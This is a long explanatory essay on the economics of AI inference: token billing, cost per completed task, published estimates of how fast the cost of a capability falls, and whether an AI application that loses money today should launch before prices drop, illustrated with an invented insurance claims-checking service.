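# Falling AI inference costs and when to launch an application

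## What an AI application pays per task and the case for launching early

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an output. Most companies that build applications on large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) rent access to the models from a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which charges for every use. Each use of an AI application therefore adds to the company's bill, whereas one more use of conventional software costs its operator almost nothing. If customers pay less than their use costs, the company loses more money as usage grows.

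Such a loss may not last, because the price of a given level of model performance has been falling fast for years. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, on what firms pay for tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge. The effective price fell 41% between March and September 2026. An application that loses money today could break even within months, with no change to the product. Its operator can launch now and cover the losses until then, build now and launch later, or wait. The choice depends first on what a single task costs.

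### How suppliers bill for inference

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a long one. Anthropic's price list, *Pricing* (autumn 2026), equates a token with about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word letter is roughly 2,000 tokens. Suppliers quote prices in dollars per million tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies usage data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. It distinguishes four kinds of token on the bill.

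The operator sends input tokens, which include instructions, documents and the conversation so far, and the model generates output tokens in reply. Output tokens typically cost five times as much as input tokens on current OpenAI and Anthropic price lists, because a model processes the prompt in one pass but generates its answer one token at a time.

Reasoning tokens are working text that the model generates before it answers. Operators who use OpenAI's models cannot see this text, but they pay for it at the output rate. In a sample usage record from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the visible answer makes up less than a seventh of the billed output. OpenAI warns that a response can reach its length limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the operator pays but receives no visible answer.

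Cached tokens are input that the supplier has already processed and kept for reuse. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. On most of its models, each reuse then costs a tenth of the normal input price, so caching saves money after a single reuse.

OpenAI calculates the charge by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session with its model Claude Opus 5. The session uses 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million ($0.25) and 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million ($0.375), and an hourly fee adds $0.08, for a total of $0.705. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to $0.525, excluding the charge for storing the text in the cache.

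Output costs more per token, but input tends to account for most of the cost of agents, which are applications where the model works in many rounds. After each step, such as opening a file or running a search, the whole record so far, including the result, is fed back to the model as input. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents built on eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, and input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agents repeatedly viewed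 and edited the same files.

Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes the same spread from the user's side: one session opens the two relevant files and makes the fix, while another opens a dozen files before making the same fix. Token use also differed among the eight models. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may use fewer tokens, but agents still work by re-sending context. An operator therefore cannot work out the cost of a task from a price list alone and has to run the task many times and take the average.

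### A claims-checking service at invented prices

For example, an insurer might submit a claim file to an AI application that checks whether the policy covers the loss and whether the documents support the amount. All prices and quantities in this example are invented, but the token prices happen to match those of two real models. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

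One attempt at a claim uses 200,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. Sending a file of 20,000 tokens, about 15,000 words, through the model in ten successive rounds is enough to reach that input total, and most of the output would be reasoning that nobody reads. Four in five attempts succeed, and the service detects and retries the failures.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Input for one attempt | 200,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 | $0.40 |
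| Output for one attempt | 40,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 | $0.40 |
| One attempt | $0.40 + $0.40 | $0.80 |
| One completed task | $0.80 / 0.8 | $1.00 |
| Price the customer pays | | $0.40 |
| Loss per completed task | $1.00 − $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Loss per year at today's prices | $0.60 × 1,000,000 tasks | $600,000 |

The step from $0.80 to $1.00 is the cost of failure. Out of 100 claims, 20 need a second attempt, 4 of those need a third, and so on, which adds up to 125 attempts for 100 finished claims. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give the general rule. If C is the expected cost of one attempt and R the probability that an attempt succeeds, the expected cost of one correct result is

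$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

A completed claim would cost $1.60 at a 50% success rate and $0.84 at 95%. A model at half the price per attempt that succeeded only 30% of the time would cost $1.33 per completed claim, more than the model it replaced.

The rule assumes that attempts are independent, so that a claim which has just failed is as likely as any other to succeed next time. In practice, some tasks fail repeatedly. In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, all eight models solved 230 of the 500 problems and all eight failed on another 100, and the models generally spent more tokens on the problems they failed to solve. Suppose the claims model handles 80% of claims correctly every time and never handles the remaining 20% correctly. An operator that gives up after five attempts spends $4.00 on each claim the model cannot handle, which raises the cost per completed task to $1.80. The $1.00 in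 the table is therefore optimistic. It also assumes that the service can recognise a bad result for free, when a person may have to check. The example initially sets the operator's other running costs (staff, hosting, support) to zero to focus on the model bill.

At Anthropic's rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5, caching would cut the input cost per attempt from $0.40 to about $0.09 if the first round stores the 20,000-token file and the nine later rounds read it back. A completed claim would then cost about $0.61, and the loss would shrink from $0.60 to $0.21. Anthropic also takes 50% off work that can wait for batch processing. These savings are available now, so an operator should use them before relying on future price cuts. In the example, $2 and $10 are the average rates after all available discounts.

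### When an application is marginal

An application is marginal if expected price falls would soon erase its loss per task. The claims service needs its cost per completed task to fall by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40. If that cost fell at the pace Roytburg reports for tokens, the drop would take a little over ten months, which seems just soon enough for the service to count as marginal. Under a more cautious forecast, it would not. An application that cost $1.00 per task and sold for one cent would not be marginal in any useful sense, because its cost would need to fall by 99%.

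Falling token prices can make an application profitable only if its losses come from inference. Suppose the claims service had to pay a person $0.50 to review each finding. That alone would exceed the $0.40 at which the service breaks even, so it would lose $0.10 a claim even if the model were free.

The idea of launching early goes back at least to *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, a letter by the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng in the newsletter The Batch on 28 August 2024. Ng (2024) suggested that an application "marginally too expensive to run today" may be worth deploying anyway, in anticipation of lower prices. His evidence was OpenAI's price history. Assuming four input tokens for every output token, GPT-4 cost $36 per million tokens at its release in March 2023, and 17 months later its successor GPT-4o cost $4, a fall of about 79% a year.

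Before suggesting early deployment, Ng advised concentrating on building a useful application rather than on cutting its token costs. He kept hearing from teams that calculated the costs and were surprised at how cheap the models were to use. An assistant that used 100 tokens per second continuously would have cost $1.44 an hour at the GPT-4o price. Some applications that look only marginally viable are already economical.

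### The case for launching before prices fall

Three months after Ng's letter, Appenzeller (2024) named the trend and measured its rate in *Welcome to LLMflation*. He fixed a level of performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and looked up the cheapest model that reached it each month. In November 2021, the only model that scored 42 was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small version of Meta's Llama reached the same score for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price fell by a factor of about 62 in 20 months, slightly faster than tenfold a year.

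Appenzeller traced the decline to several independent causes: better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, more efficient software, smaller models that match older large ones, better training after the initial phase, and competition among companies that host open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published, so any company can run and sell them). He expected some of these, including the gains from lower precision, to slow, and did not promise that the rate would hold. He also conceded that developers can train a model to do well on MMLU, which would make cheap models look better than they are. The essay is now two years old, and its publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies and stands to gain from founders' optimism. But a thousandfold fall would still be large even if the measurement were off by a good deal.

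Together, Ng's suggestion and Appenzeller's history make a strong argument for launching the claims service. The operator should never lose more than $0.60 on a completed claim, and that loss shrinks each time a cheaper model meets the standard that insurers require. The loss disappears in under five months at Appenzeller's rate and in about seven at Ng's. If either rate holds and volume stays level, the operator will lose far less than the full $600,000. Because the price decline has several causes, it would slow but not stop if one of them fell short.

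Much of the work around the model takes months, whatever tokens cost. The operator has to win over insurers, connect to their systems and collect the cases that the model gets wrong. A company that waits to start this work until falling token prices make the application profitable will start at the same time as everyone else who follows those prices. Rivals may not wait that long. *The economics of pricing LLM tokens* (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Ding on the difficulty facing a company that charges sensibly for use while a venture-funded competitor offers unlimited use for $20 a month.

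Ding does not support the strategy, and his main objection affects how Appenzeller's figures should be read. The tenfold decline is for a fixed level of performance. The best model of late 2024, OpenAI's o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. *The cost to run LLM-powered apps is getting out of hand* quotes Ding's reply to founders who expect models to cost a tenth as much next year: "and your users will expect 20x more from them". This is a serious problem for products whose users always want the newest model, such as coding assistants. It matters less for claims checking, where a task that a model does well enough today will mostly be the same next year. Operators who want to rely on falling prices do best to choose work with a fixed standard.

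### Building ahead, launching at a loss, and waiting

Others have since given advice that, on a quick reading, seems the same as Ng's. Maruthavanan, a partner at a start-up accelerator, observed in *The AI cost collapse is changing what's possible for startups* (2025) that thriving companies build for "the economic reality that's coming". Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, advises founders to do as his team does: "We build for the model six months from now" (transcript in Versolexis, *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*). In Anthropic's *Q&A* with Ramp, two of Ramp's technical staff explain why they refuse to build for the model that exists today.

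Cherny and Maruthavanan both recommend building ahead, which means spending on development now for a model or a price that does not exist yet. Cherny's point is about capability. He says a founder should aim at tasks that models do badly now, because they will soon do them well. Maruthavanan does consider costs, but his point is about design and being ready when prices drop. Neither advises selling below cost. The expense of building ahead is mostly engineers' time, which does not grow with the number of customers, and the operator can delay the launch until a task is profitable.

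Launching at a loss means charging customers less than the service costs to run. The loss grows with every task, so gaining customers increases it. At today's prices, the service loses $50,000 in its first month at a million claims a year and $100,000 at two million. An operator can cap the volume, but it still loses money from the first day, and its customers come to expect a price of $0.40. Of the writers above, only Ng clearly suggests launching at a loss, and he wrote that it "may be worth" doing for applications that fall slightly short of breaking even.

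A company that waits spends nothing on development or subsidies until prices or models have changed. It starts later, but it can see what actually happened to prices, and a newer model may do out of the box what its engineers would have spent half a year building.

The three choices need different evidence. Building ahead is worthwhile if suitable models arrive at any time within a year or so. The date matters much more for a launch at a loss, because each month of delay adds to the losses, and the savings have to reach this operator for this task. Evidence that justifies building ahead can therefore fall well short of justifying a launch, though people enthusiastic about falling prices tend to treat it as enough for both.

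Neely (2026), in *The price of a free input*, argues against launching at a loss. Neely, who advises companies on technology and commercial strategy, imagines a founder whose customer will pay only $10 for a task that costs $12 to deliver. He writes that a forecast of token prices "is not a margin plan", because relying on one means betting on a supplier's pricing, a model's quality and the absence of extra costs for checking, support and liability, none of which the founder controls. Neely wants a business to be able to survive at today's delivered cost, including failures and human intervention, before it counts on future savings. The founder in his example needs costs to fall by a sixth, whereas the claims service needs them to fall by 60%, so it fails his test badly.

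Neely calls such a business an experiment subsidised by a forecast. The description is fair, but companies often pay for experiments, and this is sensible when they know how much the experiment could cost and can stop it. Neely rules out treating the forecast as income. He does not argue against building before costs fall, and he accepts that falling costs can improve a product that already covers its costs.

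Three further objections apply even if the price forecast is right. First, lower prices may not bring the volume that an early launch depends on. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that a price war is increasing use, but Demirer and colleagues estimate that in the short run a 1% price cut raises use of a given model from a given supplier by only slightly more than 1%. Second, a cheaper model helps only operators that are not locked in to their current one, and Ng himself calls the testing needed to switch a major barrier. Third, operators may not keep the savings as margin. Erten (2026), writing from Appenzeller's own firm, warns in *How AI Applications Earn Their Premium* that more capable models and easier development tools also make parts of an application easier for customers to replace.

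## Estimating how fast the cost will fall

The claims service breaks even once its cost per completed task has fallen by 60%. How long that takes depends on the rate of decline, which published estimates put at anywhere from 7% to a factor of 900 a year. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers measured, so an operator can narrow it by finding the measurement most like its own bill.

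Studies give the fall in price as a percentage, a factor or a change in logarithms. A price that falls by 80% in a year ends at a fifth of its old level, which is a fivefold fall. Economists like logarithms because log changes over successive periods add up. If the log of a price falls by $g$ a year, the price falls by a factor of $e^{g}$, or by a percentage of $1 - e^{-g}$. When $g$ is small, the log decline and the percentage are almost the same, so a log decline of 0.07 is a fall of about 7%. Larger values need converting, because a log decline of 0.51 is a fall of 40% and one of 2.30 is a fall of 90%, or tenfold.

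The log form also gives the break-even date directly. If a completed task costs C today, the customer pays V and there are no other running costs, the operator breaks even after

$$T = \frac{\ln(C/V)}{g}$$

years. For the claims service, ln(1.00/0.40) is about 0.92. At a fall of 40% a year, where g is 0.51, the wait is 1.8 years.

### The cheapest model that passes a test

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI used much the same method as Appenzeller, but on six benchmarks (standard tests for scoring models) instead of one. For each score that had set a record, Epoch listed the successively cheaper models that matched it and fitted an exponential curve to their prices per token. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, the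 price fell by a factor of 40 a year.

These numbers come from old data, which end in February 2025 and contain only 36 distinct prices. The steepest curve, for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models released within seven months of 2024. Over that period, the price fell by a factor of about 60, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The figure of "900 times a year" comes from extending that curve for another five months. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist.

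A price per token says little about the bill if one model needs many more tokens than another, and Epoch AI left out reasoning models for that reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper first released in November 2025, priced the whole test instead. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

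$$\ln P_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(s_i) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where P is the cost of running the test on model i at time t and s is the model's score. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a given score, which is what an operator with a fixed standard wants to know.

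The main results cover only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. Among these, cost fell each year by a factor of 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 10 times a year. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 2.4 to 11.5 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.7 to 32 on SWE-bench Verified, which had 13 data points. A factor below one means that the cost rose. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three benchmarks to the work of an agent such as the claims checker, but it is also the one on which costs may have stayed flat.

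The newest estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), by the same group as the 2025 study. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of the original (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), a summary of the report, gives a striking example. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

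Costs have fallen by a similar amount on a mixed set of tasks. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, written in August 2026 by Benjamin Dichter of the neuroscience software consultancy CatalystNeuro, uses data from Artificial Analysis, which tests models and records their prices. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into one index, with about a third of the weight on multi-step agentic work. Reaching the same score on this index cost $1.22 per task in February and $0.022 in August. Dichter wanted a model to read about ten thousand papers and decide whether each had reused a shared dataset. He estimates that one full pass costs a little over $100, compared with several thousand dollars for the same capability at March prices. The job became affordable within about five months, and a developer who launches an application early is relying on this kind of change.

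### The price of the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines prices across the whole market, whereas an operator who follows the cheapest adequate model tracks only the lowest price for the capability they need. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for text and code models and estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

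The paper compares two ways of tracking price. The matched-model price follows each model's listing from month to month, and it fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logs). Suppliers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. They release a better one at a similar price, and a matched-model index doesn't capture that improvement. The quality-adjusted price tracks the price of a constant level of capability, using the month effects from a regression of posted prices on capability. It fell by 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly over the same months, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from more capable models at roughly the old prices.

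If the operator of the claims service kept its present model and the list price fell 7% a year, it would take about 13 years to break even. The operator has to change models to get the faster fall in price.

Zhu acknowledges that the 40% depends heavily on choices of method. The estimated log decline ranges from 0.34 to 0.89, or 29% to 59% a year, depending on how errors in the capability scores are handled and which benchmarks are used. Of the ten benchmarks that tie older and newer models to a single scale, six behave differently for models released in different years. Test questions leaking into training data could cause this, but so could other differences between the years. Dropping the six hardly changes the ranking of the models but slows the estimated fall to between 29% and 32% a year. Any study that looks for a cheap model with the same score as an expensive one will overstate the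 fall if the cheap model was trained on the test questions.

The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

Readers relying on a summary of this paper should check which version it describes. The first version, from August, gave annual log declines of 0.73 for the quality-adjusted price and 0.10 for matched models, or 52% and 10% a year. It included August 2026, the only month whose prices Zhu took from live rather than archived web pages. The live pages listed a largely different set of offers, and the index dropped. But the median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August, so the drop came from the change of source. The November version uses data only through July.

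That version also withdraws an earlier result on the price of a completed task. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests, but had only one measurement of those token counts, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. The longest of the resulting series is compatible with anything from a 46% yearly fall to a fourfold rise, so the paper does not establish whether the quality-adjusted price per task fell. Its task prices also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cheapest frontier in Roodman's data, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

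The Ramp data that Roytburg reported in Fortune are closer than list prices to what companies actually pay. The average price fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, a rate of about 65% a year. Part of this fall came from companies shifting away from the most advanced models, whose share of use dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. The comparison also starts from a peak, so the fall looks steeper than it would from an ordinary month.

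### Why the estimates disagree

The table converts each result into the same units and adds the time the claims service would need for its 60% fall.

| Source | What it follows | Period | Yearly factor | Yearly fall | Time to fall 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at a score, per token | Nov 2021–Feb 2025 | 50 (median) | 98% | 3 months |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to a score, whole test | 2023–2026 | 13 | 92% | 4 months |
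| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest models at a score, whole test | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 5 to 10 | 80–90% | 5 to 7 months |
| Ramp data in Fortune | Average price paid, per token | Mar–Sep 2026 | 2.9 | 65% | 10 months |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | All list prices at constant capability, per token | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.7 | 40% | 22 months |
| Zhu, matched-model | The same model's list price, per token | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.07 | 7% | 13 years |

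Estimates differ most depending on whether they track the cheapest models or the whole market. Using a single dataset, Gundlach and colleagues found that the best-value open-weight models on GPQA Diamond became 4.6 times cheaper a year, while open-weight models as a whole became 1.2 times cheaper. A company that always buys the cheapest model that is good enough will see prices fall at roughly the first rate. Many other models were built for speed or for skills the benchmark doesn't test, so their prices need not fall as fast.

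This can't fully explain the difference, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability and found a much slower fall than Roodman did. That price fell by 37% a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% a year for models above that month's 75th percentile. Two other differences probably explain much of the remaining gap. First, Zhu measures the price of a token, while Roodman measures the cost of an answer, and a newer model may need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. Second, Zhu uses capability levels that several models had already reached when the data begin, and prices fall more slowly for established levels than for new ones.

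Measuring cost per test instead of per token can raise or lower the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues say this is one reason their figures are lower than Epoch AI's, because reasoning models use so many tokens. But when Epoch AI compared the two measures on its own data, which excluded reasoning models, the results were fairly close. The widest gap was between cost per test falling 200-fold a year and cost per token falling 400-fold.

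One reason they give for finding a slower decline than earlier studies is that they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, so a few spectacular releases counted for less. This is likelier than their suggestion that earlier studies caught the unusually rapid first years of a new technology, which fits the evidence less well. When Epoch AI dropped everything before January 2024, its median rate of decline rose from 50 times a year to 200.

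The rate of decline also depends on the benchmark. In Roodman's data, costs fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics and 7 to 10 on game puzzles. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026). An operator relying on a forecast of falling costs for that kind of work would have seemed badly wrong for months, until the drop made the forecast look right.

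The claims service can choose its model freely and pays for whole tasks, so Roodman and Gundlach et al. measure the right thing for it, but they measure it on exam questions. A claim file is long and untidy, an agent works through it in many rounds, and nobody has published a price history for such work. The rates they found on exam questions are better treated as what a well-placed operator might achieve than as what an average one should expect.

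### What drives the fall, and why it slows

Whether a rate will last depends partly on its causes. Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall into hardware, algorithms and competition. For hardware, they use an existing estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing drops 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. To isolate algorithms, they use open-weight models, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the best-value open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year, and dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of hardware leaves 3.2. The figure for AIME is 3.3. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, small models that learn from the outputs of large ones, and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

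Competition is what is left over. Closed models fell faster than open-weight ones, and the paper reads the difference as shrinking profit margins. A rough idea of its size comes from comparing all models with open-weight models alone. On GPQA Diamond the ratio is 5.3 to 4.6, so competition adds a factor of only 1.15, and the pieces multiply back to the total:

$$1.43 \times 3.2 \times 1.15 \approx 5.3$$

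On AIME the ratio is about 2.5, which would make competition nearly as important as algorithms. The remainder varies so much between the two tests that it is a weak estimate. It still matters for a forecast, because algorithms can keep improving for years, whereas margins can shrink only until suppliers sell at cost, and some may already be selling below it. The threefold fall from algorithms therefore looks like the safest part of the decline to extrapolate.

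The cost of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given score falls 66% a quarter (equivalent to 75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that the first supplier to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then remove. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar pattern across score bands on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

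A forecast that uses one constant rate will be wrong because the cost of a task falls more slowly the longer models have been able to do it. Suppose the log rate declines in a straight line over two years, from the opening rate to the rate for a two-year-old level. The cost at the end is then about 350 times lower than at the start. Extending the opening rate would predict a cost 5,600 times lower, which is too low by a factor of 16. The average rate of 47% a quarter is also too fast for a task that models have been able to do for a long time. A 60% fall takes two and a half months at the opening rate, a little over four at the average rate and seven at the rate for a two-year-old level.

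So it helps to know when models first reached the required level of performance. The operator of the claims service can test this by running a sample of claims through older models that are still on sale. If nothing released before this summer meets the insurers' standard, the fastest price declines are probably still to come. If a model from 2024 meets it, most of the easy savings have already happened, and the operator should check whether it needs its more expensive present model.

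### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

A forecast of token prices covers only part of the cost of a task. If p is the average price of a token, n the number of tokens per attempt and R the share of attempts that succeed, the rule from Erol and colleagues becomes

$$v = \frac{p \times n}{R}$$

Suppose the token price falls fivefold, and the claims service moves to a newer model that reasons at greater length and uses four times as many tokens. An attempt that cost $0.80 now costs $0.64, a fall of only 20% despite the 80% fall in the token price. At the same success rate, the cost of a completed claim falls from $1.00 to $0.80, which is still twice what the customer pays. Longer reasoning might raise the success rate. If 95% of attempts succeeded, a completed claim would cost $0.67. But even if every attempt succeeded, it would cost $0.64, which is still more than the customer pays.

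The model with the lowest list price may therefore not be the cheapest to run. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* finds that open-weight models tend to use more tokens than closed ones on similar tasks, which offsets some of their price advantage. Many models give operators some control over token use by letting them set the amount of reasoning. In the data from CatalystNeuro, GPT-5.6 Luna scores 34 on the Artificial Analysis index at its low setting and 50 at its extra-high setting. An operator whose service needs only a score of 34 has no reason to pay for the longer answers.

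According to gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by getting them to think longer, with longer chains of reasoning, more tool use and more steps. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. A developer pays for training once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every use, so if progress depends on it, better models will stay expensive to run.

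Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, replied with results from FrontierMath. As gu-log describes them, one model matched another's score while writing far less. If models can learn to reach the same answer with less text, the cost of a capability when it first appears is a poor guide to its cost later.

Gundlach and colleagues offer evidence for both men's views. The cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score has fallen. To show how both can happen, they imagine that inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, so the best result costs ten times more. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending, as Ord would predict. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, higher spending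 explained much less of the progress. They tentatively suggest that reinforcement learning helped a good deal on those two tests without directly raising the cost of inference, which conflicts with the mechanism Ord proposes.

The disagreement matters less to the claims service, because its standard is fixed and the operator can choose not to use longer reasoning that doesn't lower the cost per completed claim. Ord's worry would apply if insurers raised their standard once better checking became available.

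### Forecasting the cost of one's own task

None of the published rates describes claims checking, but an operator can measure its own rate. It needs a fixed set of real tasks with known answers, say 200 past claims decided by experienced staff. It should keep the set private so that the answers do not enter a model's training data. Once a quarter, it runs the set several times through its present model and several cheaper candidates, trying more than one reasoning setting. For each, it records the tokens, failures and retries, and calculates the cost per completed task. It should track the lowest cost among the models that meet the insurers' standard.

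Running 200 claims three times through five models costs $2,400 at $0.80 an attempt, and less if the candidates are cheaper. That is small next to the $150,000 a quarter the service would lose at today's prices with a million claims a year. But 200 claims give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the true rate is 80%, the measured rate can easily be five or six points too high or too low. A candidate that scores 76% where the present model scores 80% may therefore be just as good, and the operator would need to test more claims to find out.

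A new operator can estimate its first trend without waiting a year by running the same claims through older models and applying the prices those models had at release. This gives a rough history of the cost of its own task and shows when the required level of performance first became available.

Until the operator has that history, it needs rates from elsewhere, and the evidence varies enough to justify using more than one. A slow rate of 40% a year follows Zhu's quality-adjusted index. A middle rate of threefold a year matches the contribution of algorithms in Gundlach and colleagues and is close to the pace of the Ramp data. A fast rate of tenfold a year is the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range and a little below Roodman's average. The middle rate is a judgement, set below the headline results for the cheapest models because leaked test questions can inflate cheap models' scores and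 because the evidence of a fall is weakest for long agentic work. At these rates, the cost of a completed claim would fall as follows.

| Rate | Yearly fall | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | $0.88 | $0.77 | $0.60 | $0.36 | 22 months |
| Middle | 67% | $0.76 | $0.58 | $0.33 | $0.11 | 10 months |
| Fast | 90% | $0.56 | $0.32 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 5 months |

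Counting from early December 2026, the service would break even around the end of April 2027 at the fast rate, in October 2027 at the middle rate and in September 2028 at the slow one.

These dates are slightly too early because they assume that the cost falls smoothly. The operator's cost falls only when it switches to a cheaper model. If a suitable model appears every six months and brings the cost down to the curve each time, the service breaks even after 6, 12 and 24 months instead of 5, 10 and 22.

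Costs other than the model delay break-even further. If spot checks by staff add $0.10 to each claim, the model's cost per claim has to fall by 70%, to $0.30. On the smooth curves, that takes about 6, 13 and 28 months.

The cost could fall more slowly than the slow rate assumes. Zhu's index did not change in the first seven months of 2026, and an operator with a long contract or an unusual task could go even longer without a fall in cost. The plan should include a case in which the cost stays at $1.00, so that the operator knows what would happen if prices stopped falling.

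Each quarterly test lets the operator check its assumed rate of decline. A drop from $1.00 to $0.76 in one quarter fits the middle rate. A quarter with no drop is only weak evidence against it, because past declines came in jumps with long gaps between them. But if a completed claim still costs $1.00 next March, break-even at the middle rate would come in January 2028, three months later than today's estimate. The operator should plan on the later date even if it still believes in the rate.

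## Judging whether suppliers can keep prices low

The slow, middle and fast forecasts all start from today's price list and include no price increases. That is reasonable if suppliers charge less because models have become cheaper to run, but risky if they are selling below cost to win customers, because a discount lasts only as long as someone is willing to fund it. Suppliers do not publish what each model costs to serve, so an operator has to infer it from their accounts, the size and terms of their price cuts, and what other companies charge to run comparable models.

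### A loss-making supplier can earn money on every token

Anthropic and OpenAI both lost money in 2025, but not necessarily on each token. Epoch AI's breakdown, based on projections that The Information reported in December 2025, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.5 billion and the cost of serving customers at about $2.7 billion, a gross margin of 40%. Training cost another $4.1 billion and everything else about $2.9 billion, which turned a $1.8 billion surplus into a $5.2 billion loss. OpenAI's finances were similar on a larger scale. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* puts its gross margin at 33%, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion.

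Serving costs rise with every token sold, but training costs don't depend on how much customers use the model. A supplier that charges less than its serving cost loses more as use grows, and can stop the loss only by raising prices, rationing use or becoming more efficient. A supplier whose prices cover serving but not training still gains from each extra customer, so raising prices could leave it worse off if enough customers left.

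SiliconANGLE (2026) objects that training belongs in the cost of goods sold, not in research spending. This is partly right, because a supplier that stops training will soon have an outdated product. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute (computing capacity) is growing fourfold a year, and someone must eventually pay for that. But the money for training an existing model is already spent, so its supplier gains by selling it at any price above the serving cost. Suppliers are more likely to recover training costs from their newest and strongest models, where they have the fewest rivals. The claims service has a fixed standard, so it does not need those models.

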